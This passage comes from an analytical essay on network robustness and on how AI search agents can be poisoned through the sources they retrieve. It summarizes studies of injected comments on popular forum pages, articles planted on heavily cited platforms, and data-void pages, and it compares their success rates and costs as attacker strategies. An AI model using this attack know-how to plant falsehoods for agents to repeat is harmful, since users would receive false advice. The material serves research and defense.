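| 90% with degree 2, 10% with degree 22 | 13 | 92% | 9.5% | 77% |
| 90% with degree 3, 10% with degree 13 | 6.25 | 81% | 33% | 75% |

The last column shows that the attacker has to destroy about the same share of links in all three networks. With very large hubs, the attacker can do this by removing fewer nodes. *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) also found that power-law networks were no more fragile under attack than Poisson ones when the damage was counted in links. It concluded that the fragility has less to do with the presence of hubs than with the large number of nodes that have very few links. The third network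 fits this conclusion, since one extra link per ordinary node is enough to hold it together without any hubs.

This also means that an attack on hubs is efficient only when measured by the number of nodes removed. The theory leaves out the effort of removing each node. If removing a node with 22 links took eleven times as much effort as removing one with 2, most of the attacker's advantage would disappear.

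### Attackers who know only some of the hubs

So far we have assumed that the attacker has a complete map and removes hubs in order, starting with the most connected. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, Gallos, Cohen and colleagues asked how much worse an attacker would do with partial knowledge. They made each node's chance of being hit next proportional to k^a, where k is the node's number of links. When a = 0, the hits are random, and when a is large, they almost always fall on hubs. Values in between represent attackers who tend to find hubs but often miss.

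In a scale-free network with a power-law exponent of 2.5, random hits have to remove practically every node to break the network apart. With a = 1, a node with ten times as many links is ten times as likely to be hit, and about one hit in five falls on the best-connected 1% of nodes. This attack is still fairly poorly targeted, but it lowers the threshold to about 25% of nodes. An attacker who knows all the hubs needs to remove about 7%.

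So most of the protection against accidents is gone long before the attacker has complete knowledge. An attacker may not need a map of the network to reach a = 1. Picking a random link and removing the node at one end selects nodes in proportion to their degree, because hubs have more links. Full knowledge still helps, since an attacker who has it removes less than a third as many nodes.

Gallos and colleagues also considered the opposite case, in which hubs are harder to knock out than other nodes. In their example, the main routers of a university network might be down about a tenth as often as the computers at its edge. The hubs' extra reliability hardly matters for accidents in a large scale-free network, because the threshold is already close to 100%.

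### How large the contrast really is

Part of the original experiment was wrong. Albert and colleagues reported that the Poisson network fell apart when 28% of its nodes failed at random, but the formula above gives 75% for that network. *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed an *Erratum* in January 2001. Gootenberg (2011) writes in *Robustness and Evolution of Scale-Free Networks in Biology* that the corrected figures show Poisson networks holding together nearly as well as scale-free ones under random failure. Albert and colleagues maintained that their conclusions still held. Gootenberg's own simulations, with about 3,000 nodes, agreed closely with the original result for attacks on the scale-free network, which collapsed after about 18% of the nodes were removed. However, his Poisson network was more vulnerable to random failure than the one in the correction.

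The threshold of nearly 100% for accidents also assumes an infinitely large network. Magnien and colleagues simulated power-law networks of 100,000 nodes with α = 2.5, counting a network as broken once its largest component held less than 5% of the nodes. These networks broke after 74% of their nodes failed at random, compared with 59% for Poisson networks with the same average degree. Under attack, the power-law networks broke at 3.8% and the Poisson networks at 19%. The power-law networks' advantage under accidents is therefore modest compared with their disadvantage under attack, which is about fivefold.

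A network can also keep a giant component and still work poorly in practice. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, studied a power-law network that approximated the reported structure of the Internet. When each node failed with probability 0.5, only about a quarter of the surviving nodes were still in the giant component. The network had survived by the definition used above, but most of its users would probably have considered it to have failed.

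### Whether real networks look like the model

The derivation assumes that links join nodes at random, given their degrees. The hubs then tend to link to each other and form a core that connects the rest of the network. Real networks can have the same degrees but a very different layout.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, compared scale-free models with the way engineers actually build the Internet. They found that the network of routers, the machines that pass data along, lacks most of the features those models predict, according to the news report *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005). Their alternative model has no vulnerable hubs at the center, according to Greene, who covered the work for *Science News*. A router can handle a few very fast connections or many slow ones, so the routers with the most links tend to be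 at the edge, where they connect large numbers of customers, and the core consists of fast routers with few links. Destroying an edge router cuts off its own customers but leaves the rest of the network intact, so an attacker who targeted the routers with the most links would choose the wrong ones.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the Internet's hubs are its Achilles' heel. It means we can't tell from a degree distribution alone whether a real network is fragile. The mathematics still holds for networks that meet its assumptions, and the objection doesn't directly contradict the experiment by Albert and colleagues, because their map showed links between whole operators' networks instead of individual routers. Magnien and colleagues tested two maps of Internet routers, one with 228,263 nodes and one with 75,885, and the maps responded very differently to the removal of links.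 They warned that such maps are partial and biased, so even the result of a test on real data may depend more on how the map was drawn than on the network.

A separate objection is that true power laws may be uncommon. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset fitted power laws to nearly 1,000 network data sets from biology, technology, social life and other areas, and compared the fit with that of alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail. Only 4% of the data sets gave the strongest level of evidence for scale-free structure, and 52% gave the weakest. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues replied that real data should not be expected to follow an exact power law. They found scale-free networks considerably less rare under a definition that lets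 the distribution deviate from the pure form as long as its tail keeps the same exponent.

This dispute matters less for fragility than it seems to, because the formula for the threshold depends only on κ and doesn't require a power law. The network with degrees 2 and 22 has a high κ and collapses under attack, although its degrees take just two values. Any heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one in which very large degrees are much more common than in a Poisson distribution, can produce the same pattern. To tell whether a network is fragile in this way, we would need to check that a few nodes hold a large share of the links, that the other nodes have few links among themselves, and that the connections between different parts of the network run through the hubs.

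The remaining result is about whether the surviving nodes can still reach each other after a node and its links are removed. It assumes that the survivors keep working normally, so it doesn't cover a hub that stays in place and passes on something false.

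## Losing a source compared with a source turning false

An answer is sound if the agent found enough good sources for it, whether or not a chain of shared sources connects it to many other answers. The percolation threshold marks the point at which a network breaks into small, disconnected pieces, so users of AI agents have little reason to care about it.

An agent can also work around a missing page more easily than a false one. When a page disappears, the search index stops returning it or the fetch fails, and the agent can move on to the next result. A page with false content looks like any other page, so the agent has no obvious reason to replace it.

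### When a hub disappears

In August 2026, ChatGPT nearly stopped citing Reddit. Promptwatch, a company that tracks which websites AI services cite, found that Reddit's average share of ChatGPT Search citations fell from 3.83% between July 18 and August 7 to 0.52% between August 14 and 17, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. Before the drop, Reddit was about as close to a hub as any site ChatGPT cites, since even ChatGPT's most cited domain in the survey by Liu and colleagues had less than 4% of its citations.

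Promptwatch called the size of the drop provisional because it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection. Its figures also cover only the prompts it tracks, as Willison (2026) points out. But *The August Citation Shift* (2026), by a second tracking company, Brandlight, reports a similar drop. Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in three industries fell from 1.94% on August 9 to 0.21% on August 16. A bug at one company is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but both companies count the links that ChatGPT displays, so a change in the display could have misled both.

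The cause is less clear. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background queries that were limited to one named website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and some outlets blamed this change for Reddit's decline. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* argues that the dates don't fit. Reddit's share fell from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on August 8, and dropped below 1% only on August 14, when those queries hadn't changed for days. Willison looked for a new instruction telling ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and didn't find one.

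A similar drop in September 2025 may have been a side effect of a change at Google, which had just stopped letting outsiders request 100 search results at a time. The analyst Kevin Indig argued that companies selling search results to OpenAI probably lost access to the deeper results, where Reddit threads often appear. If he's right, Google's technical change took a hub away from another company's agent.

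In August, ChatGPT cited other sources in place of Reddit. In Brandlight's three industries, its citations to Reddit fell from 1,408 to 270 within the week, while its total citations rose by 64.5%. Much of that rise was a recovery from an earlier slump in citations in answers about health insurance, but the total also grew by 13% for hospitality and 4% for consumer goods. Across all the AI services and ten industries that Brandlight tracked, citations to LinkedIn rose by 34% and to Instagram by 12%.

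Reddit's losses were smaller at Google, where Promptwatch recorded a fall of 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode. Brandlight's summary reports changes of less than 7% for the two services, but that figure covers their citations to all websites, not just those to Reddit. ChatGPT still relied on Reddit for some questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer that took six of its eight citations from a single Reddit forum.

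Both companies serve businesses that want AI services to mention them. They count links, and neither measured whether ChatGPT's answers got better or worse. The episode is good evidence that an agent can replace a lost hub within days, but it doesn't show whether the replacements were as good. A LinkedIn post may be a poor substitute for a thread where owners complain about a product.

The removal was also incomplete. ChatGPT may have gone on retrieving Reddit pages without citing them, since it cites only a small share of the pages its searches return. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* adds that years of Reddit discussion may still influence which brands the model considers before it searches.

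Removing a source could do more harm where it has no good substitute. If the only website that documents a drug interaction goes down, the next search result may be somebody's guess. An attacker could take the accurate page offline so that agents find a false one instead. Losing an entire search index would be more serious still, because agents also need the index to find substitutes.

Unstable hubs make an attacker's work harder. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported another sharp change in November, when ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by up to 90% although their Google rankings were stable. An attacker who had spent months getting content onto one of those sites could have lost most of their audience on ChatGPT.

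### When a hub turns false

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 14.6 points, or 0.93%, in three minutes, which briefly wiped out $136.5 billion of its value. Prices recovered within minutes.

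The attack worked because people and programs were still reading the account and relying on it. If the hackers had only shut it down, traders would have got their news elsewhere and the market would hardly have moved.

It is uncertain how much of the damage automated traders did. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) gives the usual account, that trading bots picked up the tweet within seconds as a sign of bad news. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, saw it differently. The tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m., and Hunsader found that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds later, although most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds. He therefore thinks that people made the first trades, and that programs designed to follow the market then joined the selling. *Social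 Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* also considers the cause difficult to establish, because everything happened so fast and the firms keep their algorithms secret.

The case shows the harm a corrupted hub can do, but it is weaker evidence about machines that read the hub themselves, because many of the programs were reacting to other traders, according to Hunsader. The programs also weren't much like today's agents, which usually read several sources before they answer.

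The false report did its damage in minutes, but it was unusually easy to check because the White House was full of journalists. When someone took over Skype's Twitter account on New Year's Day 2014, by contrast, the owners took more than two hours to remove the intruder's message, presumably because of the holiday. A wrong dosage on a rarely visited medical page could mislead agents for far longer, because few people would notice it.

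### Reach instead of a threshold

For corruption, the useful quantity is a source's reach across all answers. A made-up example shows how concentration affects it. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, and the use of each one is proportional to its rank raised to the power −0.86. The source of rank r then has the share

s_r = r^(−0.86) / H, where H = 1 + 2^(−0.86) + … + 1000^(−0.86) ≈ 12.2.

Żatuchin fitted the exponent to the 1,000 most cited web hosts in AI answers about brands, but did not claim that citations in general follow a power law.

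The top source gets 1/12.2, or about 8%, of all citations, and the top ten get about 27%. Now let every answer cite ten sources, each chosen independently according to these shares. The chance that an answer cites a source with share s at least once is

1 − (1 − s)^10.

The top source appears in 57% of answers (1 − 0.918^10). If agents used all 1,000 sources equally, each would appear in 1% of answers.

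The same calculation works for a group of sources if s is their combined share, and it also gives the effect of removing them. Even if the agent cannot find replacements, an answer loses all its support only if all ten of its citations were to the removed sources, which has probability s^10.

| Sources hit, starting with the most used | Combined share of citations | Answers that cite at least one of them | The same, if use were equal | Answers that cite nothing else |
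|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 57% | 1% | fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 16% | 82% | 3% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 27% | 96% | 10% | 2 in a million |
| 60 | 50% | 99.9% | 46% | 1 in 1,000 |

An attacker who corrupts the top ten sources puts false material in front of the agent in 96% of answers. If the attacker deletes them instead, nearly every answer still has something to cite. The average answer would lose almost three of its ten sources, and the remaining ones might be worse, but this is much milder damage.

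Corrupting a randomly chosen source affects just under 1% of answers on average, while corrupting the top source affects about 60 times as many.

### What the example leaves out

The example exaggerates the top source's share because it has only 1,000 sources. Żatuchin's data contained 23,399 hosts, and those outside the top 1,000 received a large part of the citations. Wikipedia's actual share was 4.4%, and the top ten domains together had 11%. With ten independent citations per answer, a 4.4% share gives a reach of 36%.

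Citations within an answer aren't independent either. At ten citations per answer, the top source's 8.2% share works out to an average of 0.82 citations per answer. The source would appear in 82% of answers if agents never cited it twice in one answer, but in only 8% if it always supplied either all ten citations or none. Assuming independence gives a figure between these extremes.

Differences between topics lower a source's overall reach but raise it where the source is relevant. Suppose answers to half of all questions never cite the top source, and it gets 16.4% of the citations on the other half. Its share of all citations is still 8.2%, but its overall reach falls from 57% to 42% of answers, while its reach on the questions where it is used rises to 83%.

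The example also assumes that all agents draw on the same list, but services differ in the domains they use most. If only the services that produce a third of all answers used the top source this way, and the others never did, its reach would be 19%.

The most important simplification is that the example assumes the attacker controls the whole source. The sources in the example represent websites, but an attacker usually controls only a page, or a comment on a page. If the top website's citations are spread evenly over 1,000 pages, each page has 0.008% of all citations and appears in about 0.08% of answers, or one in 1,200. That is 700 times less often than the website appears.

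The Associated Press hackers did better than this because they controlled the agency's account, and so everything it appeared to tweet. Someone who broke into a site's publishing system could do even more, because they could rewrite old pages as well as add new ones. Attackers without this kind of access can't reach the 57%. We would have to measure attacks to learn whether attackers gain more from popular sources or from neglected questions, where a single page can dominate.

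### Harm without a collapse point

A corrupted source doesn't mislead the agent every time. Suppose that each citation of a corrupted source has an independent 30% chance of getting the falsehood into the answer (an invented figure, as before). If the corrupted sources have a combined share S, the fraction of wrong answers is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × S)^10.

Corrupting the top source makes 22% of answers wrong. This is a little more than 30% of the 57% of answers it reaches, because some answers cite it more than once. Corrupting the top two makes 32% wrong, the top three 39%, the top five 47% and the top ten 58%.

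The harm grows smoothly, and each further corrupted source adds less than the one before, because it has fewer citations and some of the answers that cite it were already wrong. One more corrupted source can spoil only the answers that use it. In a network close to its percolation threshold, however, losing one more node can cut off a large region whose own nodes are all intact.

This is only partly reassuring. A network far from its threshold has a margin of safety, because it can lose some nodes and still connect nearly all the others. The reach model has no such margin, because the first source an attacker corrupts does the most damage. An attacker who can corrupt only one source can therefore do harm without having to reach a critical number.

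### How a threshold could return

The smooth curve depends on the assumption that one corrupted source can mislead an agent regardless of what the others contain. If the agent instead believes the claim found in most of its sources, an answer with ten sources goes wrong only when at least six are corrupt and contain the same false claim. Corrupting the top ten sources, which receive 27% of citations, then makes only about 3% of answers wrong.

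Under majority voting, the tipping point comes when corrupted sources make up half of what agents read. If each answer draws on ten sources, the share of wrong answers rises gradually, from 17% to 63% as the corrupted share goes from 40% to 60%. With 100 sources per answer, it rises from 2% to 97% over the same range. An attacker in the example would have to corrupt the 60 most used sources to reach the halfway point, so majority voting protects well against small attacks but fails suddenly against very large ones.

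Real answers probably get less protection than this. The ten citations in an answer usually support different statements, so a particular dosage or date may depend on only one or two of them, too few for accurate sources to outnumber a false one.

A threshold could also appear if agents passed errors on to each other. If each wrong answer led to more than one further wrong answer on average, a single corrupted source could start a growing cascade, much as the giant component depends on a branching factor above 1. The trading programs that followed the market down in 2013 may have behaved a bit like this. The reach model does not include such links between answers.

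Without majority voting or links between agents, the analogy holds only for the difference between accidents and attacks. When use is concentrated, a random corrupted source affects few answers and a well-chosen one affects many, just as a random failure rarely hits a hub. But there is no sudden collapse, and removing a source does little harm as long as agents can find decent replacements. Only an attacker who can alter a whole website gets the full advantage of targeting hubs.

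## Whether attackers gain most from heavily used sources

An attacker who can't take over a website can still comment on a page that agents often retrieve, publish on a popular platform, or write about a subject that hardly anyone else covers. Researchers tried all three methods in 2026. Their results bear on premises 3 and 4, that attackers can corrupt heavily used sources at moderate cost and that the false content then gets into agents' answers.

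The results are easier to compare if we split an attack's success on a given set of questions into two parts:

success = exposure × uptake.

Exposure is the share of answers for which the agent retrieves the false content. Uptake, p(s) in the earlier formula, is the share of those answers that repeat that content. Exposure is like reach, but counts only answers to the test questions.

### Adding a few words to a popular page

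Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker who edits a page agents already retrieve doesn't have to compete for a place in the search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Tingwei Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how much an attacker gains from this. They asked three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, investments and dietary supplements. All three agents received Google results through the same supplier and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write their reports.

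Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved led to sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. Co-STORM retrieved 54 of these pages for at least two questions each on the same topic, STORM retrieved 163, and OmniThink retrieved 40. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions.

Thirty-seven of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages also recurred in STORM's searches, so one altered comment could have reached users of both. These three agents share a search supplier and a language model. The commercial services covered by the surveys search in different ways, and the surveys found very little overlap between their pages.

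The team simulated the attack without changing any real web pages. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever that page came up, added about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist.

| Agent | Exposure | Uptake | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
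| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the share of all reports that mentioned the invented name. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% is the uptake, which covers only reports whose agent had retrieved the altered page, so it can make the attack seem more successful than it was.

Exposure rose to between 66% and 88% when the team altered the three most retrieved pages per topic, and to between 67% and 90% when they altered every page of a forum. So on a single topic, one page can have most of the reach of an entire forum. This is much better for the attacker than the made-up example in the previous section, where a website's citations were spread evenly over 1,000 pages.

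Surrounding the false text with genuine discussion gave little protection. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads and the false text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but uptake was still between 30% and 53%.

Exposure was close to zero, though, for questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight, because hardly any user-written page recurred in the results. The team suspects that official health websites dominate those results. Uptake also varied by topic. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

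The exposure figures probably overstate what a real attacker could reach. Many of the questions on a topic were rewordings of one another, so they were likely to lead to the same pages. The team also picked its targets based on what the agents had retrieved for those same questions, which a real attacker could only approximate. It also deliberately chose subjects on which people turn to forums for advice.

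A further test used 460 more varied questions, drawn from Reddit posts about supplements and similar compounds, most of them poorly studied. The attack again targeted a single page, with Co-STORM as the agent. Exposure was 21.5%, about a third of what it had been, while uptake hardly changed at 46.5%, so 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. This is the more realistic figure for a popular page, and it's still uncomfortably high for medical advice.

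The team didn't run the attack on commercial agents because that would have meant putting false content on the live web, which it considered unethical. Instead, it checked the agents' citations for the original 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, and cited one video about cancelling a cable service 19 times. OpenAI's Deep Research cited three such pages in 176 reports. OpenAI's agent may have read many more without citing them, but the value of a popular forum thread to an attacker depends on which agent they want to reach.

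The simulation assumed that the false comment stays up, so the effect of moderation is also unknown. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums tightened their rules and reported that people were already attempting such attacks.

### Publishing on a popular platform

Liu and colleagues put content on the live web, all of it about harmless subjects. They first checked how hard it is for a stranger to publish on 22 platforms that AI services cite often or widely. In April 2026 they tried to register three new accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 test posts per account.

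On 15 of the 22 platforms tested, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms to post on, because its communities require newcomers to earn a reputation first and delete many posts. A heavily cited platform can therefore be fairly well guarded, but most of those tested were not. This is good support for premise 3 as long as corrupting a source means adding a page to it, rather than changing what other people have written there.

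The team then tested whether articles gain an advantage from being published on platforms that AI services already cite often. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They published one article of each pair on a platform that the services had cited often in the earlier survey, and the other on a platform cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. The team kept adding articles on the other platforms to see how many it would take to catch up. In the best case it took 20. In the worst case, a website that the team ran itself, 40 articles had produced no citation after a week.

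Five pairs are too few to establish a general exchange rate, and Liu and colleagues don't offer one. The platforms, the places and the time search engines took to find the articles all varied together. But the gap was large and in the same direction in all five pairs.

Citations rose more slowly than the number of articles posted on the same preferred platform. A topic with one article received 24 citations across the ten services, while a topic with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented topic, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

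Speed and price don't seem to be much of an obstacle. Some AI services cited new articles within a day, and others took more than five days. The team deleted its articles after 11 days, but several services kept citing them until the measurements ended four days later, so removing a false post doesn't immediately remove it from the answers. The team also paid a marketing company $14 to publicize an invented research topic. The company had 13 posts online within half an hour, and one AI service cited one of them within another hour. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does.

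### How often agents repeat what they retrieve

Once a false page has reached the agent, true pages may still outweigh it. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* with four miniature internets, containing 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites. The people, companies and studies were all fictitious, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Several true articles supported each correct answer. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false but plausible article at the top of the agent's first search results.

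With a single false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, a loss of almost three quarters of its correct answers. The older model o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. Although the agents could search as much as they liked, GPT-5 made about as many searches and page visits per question with the false article present (6.6) as without it (6.5). The agents also remained confident in their wrong answers. The accuracy of a small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, so the information needed to recognize that the article was false was available.

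This is close to a worst case, because the false article was written for the exact question, it was always at the top, and the agents had no knowledge of their own to compare it with. The models are also old now.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about real subjects in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They mixed fabricated pages recommending a product or service of the attacker's choosing into real search results. They assumed the agent would find these pages, so the test measures only how often models adopt the recommendation once they have found it. Across several kinds of attack, the models endorsed the attacker's choice in 13.4% of cases on average. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%.

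Premise 4 is therefore true of some agents and almost false of others, at least for attacks like these. Whether it holds also depends on what the false page contains. In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary promotional pages and pages with commands addressed to the agent had almost no effect. Pages that introduced an invented standard for judging products made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Becoming the top recommendation is harder than being mentioned, which may be why promotion looks so much weaker here than in the Cornell simulation.

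Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust the top result too much, but they didn't test any other position. Chen and colleagues varied the position of false pages in the list with Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant difference. The number of seemingly different sources that agreed did matter. One false page succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Three copies of the same source did no better than one.

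This is evidence against concentrating an attack on the biggest hub. A false claim on a hub reaches more agents, but the hub is still only one source. If the result holds for other models, an attacker might persuade an agent more easily with three modest pages on separate websites than with one famous page, provided the agent retrieves all three.

In the same paper, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fabricated add-on for AI agents in 17 of 18 cases, although it almost never fell for an attack in the main test. Chen and colleagues note that GPT models searched very little in the main test and seemed to rely on what they already knew. That would explain both results, because a model that knows the well-known tax software can ignore a page about an unknown rival, but on a new and obscure subject it has only the search results to go on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fabricated add-ons, but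 in a related test without any attack, it also rejected genuine add-ons, or the software they were for, in eight of ten cases.

### Questions that few pages answer

If agents are most vulnerable on the topics they have the least information about, an attacker may gain more by targeting questions that hardly anyone has written about than by targeting popular sources. Researchers use the term *data void* for a question or search term on which little reliable material exists.

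A simple model shows the attraction. Suppose an agent reads ten pages for each question, there are m relevant pages already, and the attacker adds one more. If all the pages are equally likely to be among the ten, the new page's exposure is

10 / (m + 1), or 100% if m is 9 or less.

If 999 pages on a subject already exist, the agent reads the false one for 1% of answers. With 99 pages, it reads the false one for 10% of answers, and with nine or fewer, it always does. The false page also makes up more of the evidence when there are few others. With one other page, half of what the agent reads is false, and with none, all of it comes from the attacker.

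This is a different kind of concentration from the one the citation surveys measured. They counted how citations were spread across the whole web, where a void page would rank at the very bottom, with a handful of citations or none. Yet it may be the only source for the few people who ask about its subject. An analyst who looked for weak points by ranking sources by use would miss it.

The live experiments by Liu and colleagues give some support to this. For each of three topics, they published nine articles, one on each of nine preferred platforms. The topics were a concept they had invented, a product they had invented, and an opinion on a subject that was already widely discussed.

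| Topic | Services that cited the articles within a week | Answers citing them, after a service's first citation | Answers repeating their details, after a service's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion with existing coverage | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

These percentages leave out services that never cited the articles, which makes the difference look smaller than it was. The ten services gave 1,004 answers in the first week, or about 335 per topic if divided evenly. On that assumption, the articles appeared in about 39% of all answers on the invented concept, 9% on the invented product and 5% on the opinion.

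With only one topic of each kind, another difference between the topics could explain the result. Nobody had written about the invented product before either, yet it did much worse than the concept, perhaps because the questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, and the web is full of both for real products. The result depends on how much other material competes to answer the question, which isn't necessarily the same as how new the name is.

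Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of data voids, reported in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 harmless false claims on subjects with little or no coverage and published one web page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. The page about the claim appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source whose content the answer used.

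How often a page appeared in answers depended heavily on the website that hosted it. Pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that the team had registered with a search engine appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that search engines had to discover by themselves never appeared, probably because they were missing from the search results. The higher rate did not require a hub. The established site was more than six years old and had a few pages in the search index and some links from other sites.

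Neither a user's choice of service nor a sceptical tone made a large difference to whether the page appeared. Only 27% of the answers that used its content included any warning that the claim was unconfirmed, so about 22% of all 504 answers passed on a fabricated claim with no warning.

The study doesn't establish that voids are easier targets than popular subjects, because Guerra and colleagues tested no well-covered subjects for comparison. They explain that success varied so much between voids that a fair comparison would have to hold the subject constant. They did attach one claim to a heavily reported news story, and it appeared in one of nine answers, but that result is only suggestive.

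Some evidence comes from the Pravda network, a large group of propaganda websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and many people feared that the network was influencing AI systems by sheer volume. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated the exercise with four chatbots and 13 questions. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

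Such links appeared in 34 of the 320 answers (about 11%) to the ten narrow questions, which concerned details that the mainstream press had hardly covered. They appeared in none of the 96 answers to three broad questions about well-known, widely debunked claims. Despite the network's large output, its links appeared only where it had little competition from other sources. The exact percentages are uncertain because the audit was small and took place on a single day in April 2025, and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot.

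Alyukov and colleagues blame gaps in reliable information more than deliberate manipulation. According to an article in Lawfare, propagandists exploit such gaps by repeating distinctive terms across fringe websites until AI systems pick them up, and these campaigns succeed because nobody else uses those terms. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, likewise notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps, known as data voids. These views are more compatible than they sound, because an agent can retrieve a page for lack of alternatives even if someone planted it deliberately.

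Attackers don't have to create the gaps either. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues, 2026) studied the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries and found that misinformation was more common when little reliable information was available. The study covered social media, searches and news, not AI answers. But it means that even a question of great public interest can lack reliable information for a while, which gives an attacker a large audience and few reliable sources to compete with.

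### Large audiences against easy targets

The table puts the main results side by side. They aren't strictly comparable, since each study counted success in its own way.

| Attack | Source | What the attacker places | Success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular page, questions on 11 topics | *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | A comment on one page per topic | 22–37% of reports mention it | Simulated |
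| Popular page, varied supplement questions | *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | A comment on one page | 10% of reports mention it | Simulated |
| Preferred platforms, opinion with existing coverage | Liu and colleagues | Nine articles | About 5% of answers cite them | Live |
| Preferred platforms, ten further invented topics | Liu and colleagues | Three articles per topic | 32% of answers cite them | Live |
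| Data voids | Guerra and colleagues | One page per void | 31% of answers cite, use or list it | Live |

In attacks on live services, three articles on an invented topic were far more effective than nine on a subject others had already covered. The only attack with a high success rate on well-covered subjects is altering a popular page, which so far has worked only in a simulation with an old model.

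A page that fills a data void may never reach a user unless somebody prompts people to ask about its claim in roughly the attacker's terms. Guerra and colleagues assumed that this had already happened. Alyukov and colleagues think people would rarely come across the Pravda claims in normal use, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject.

Suppose people ask agents 50,000 questions a month about a popular kind of supplement and 100 a month about an obscure subject (both numbers are invented). If a comment on a popular page succeeds 10% of the time, it leads to 5,000 bad answers a month, while a page about the obscure subject that succeeds 31% of the time leads to 31. The attacker would need to target about 160 such subjects to produce as many bad answers. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on their whole study, or about $19 per page including testing,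 so 160 pages would cost around $3,100.

By these numbers, an attacker gains much more from the popular page, but only if the comment stays up for the month. If a moderator deletes it after one day and the agents stop using it at once, it causes about 170 bad answers, fewer than six void pages would. It might cause none, because even the fastest services in the live experiments needed up to a day to pick up new articles. But some services kept citing deleted articles for days. Nobody has measured how long false comments survive on the pages that agents retrieve most, so we don't know which case is typical.

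Whether an attacker needs a heavily used source also depends on the goal. An attacker who wants agents to recommend a fake product to everyone who asks for the best one needs a page that agents already use, because many other pages already answer that question. But if the attacker only wants to reassure people who have heard of the product and look it up, one page that comes up in searches for its name is enough.

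The second attacker still benefits from popularity, but of the website rather than the subject. Liu and colleagues chose obscure places for their matched articles, and the articles on preferred platforms still did better. An attacker therefore seems well placed with a false page about a neglected subject on a well-used website. Agents already look there, little contradicts the page, and few people visit who would notice a mistake. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* describes a similar case from before AI agents, in which a single editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than ten years.

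## What changes when agents read each other's output

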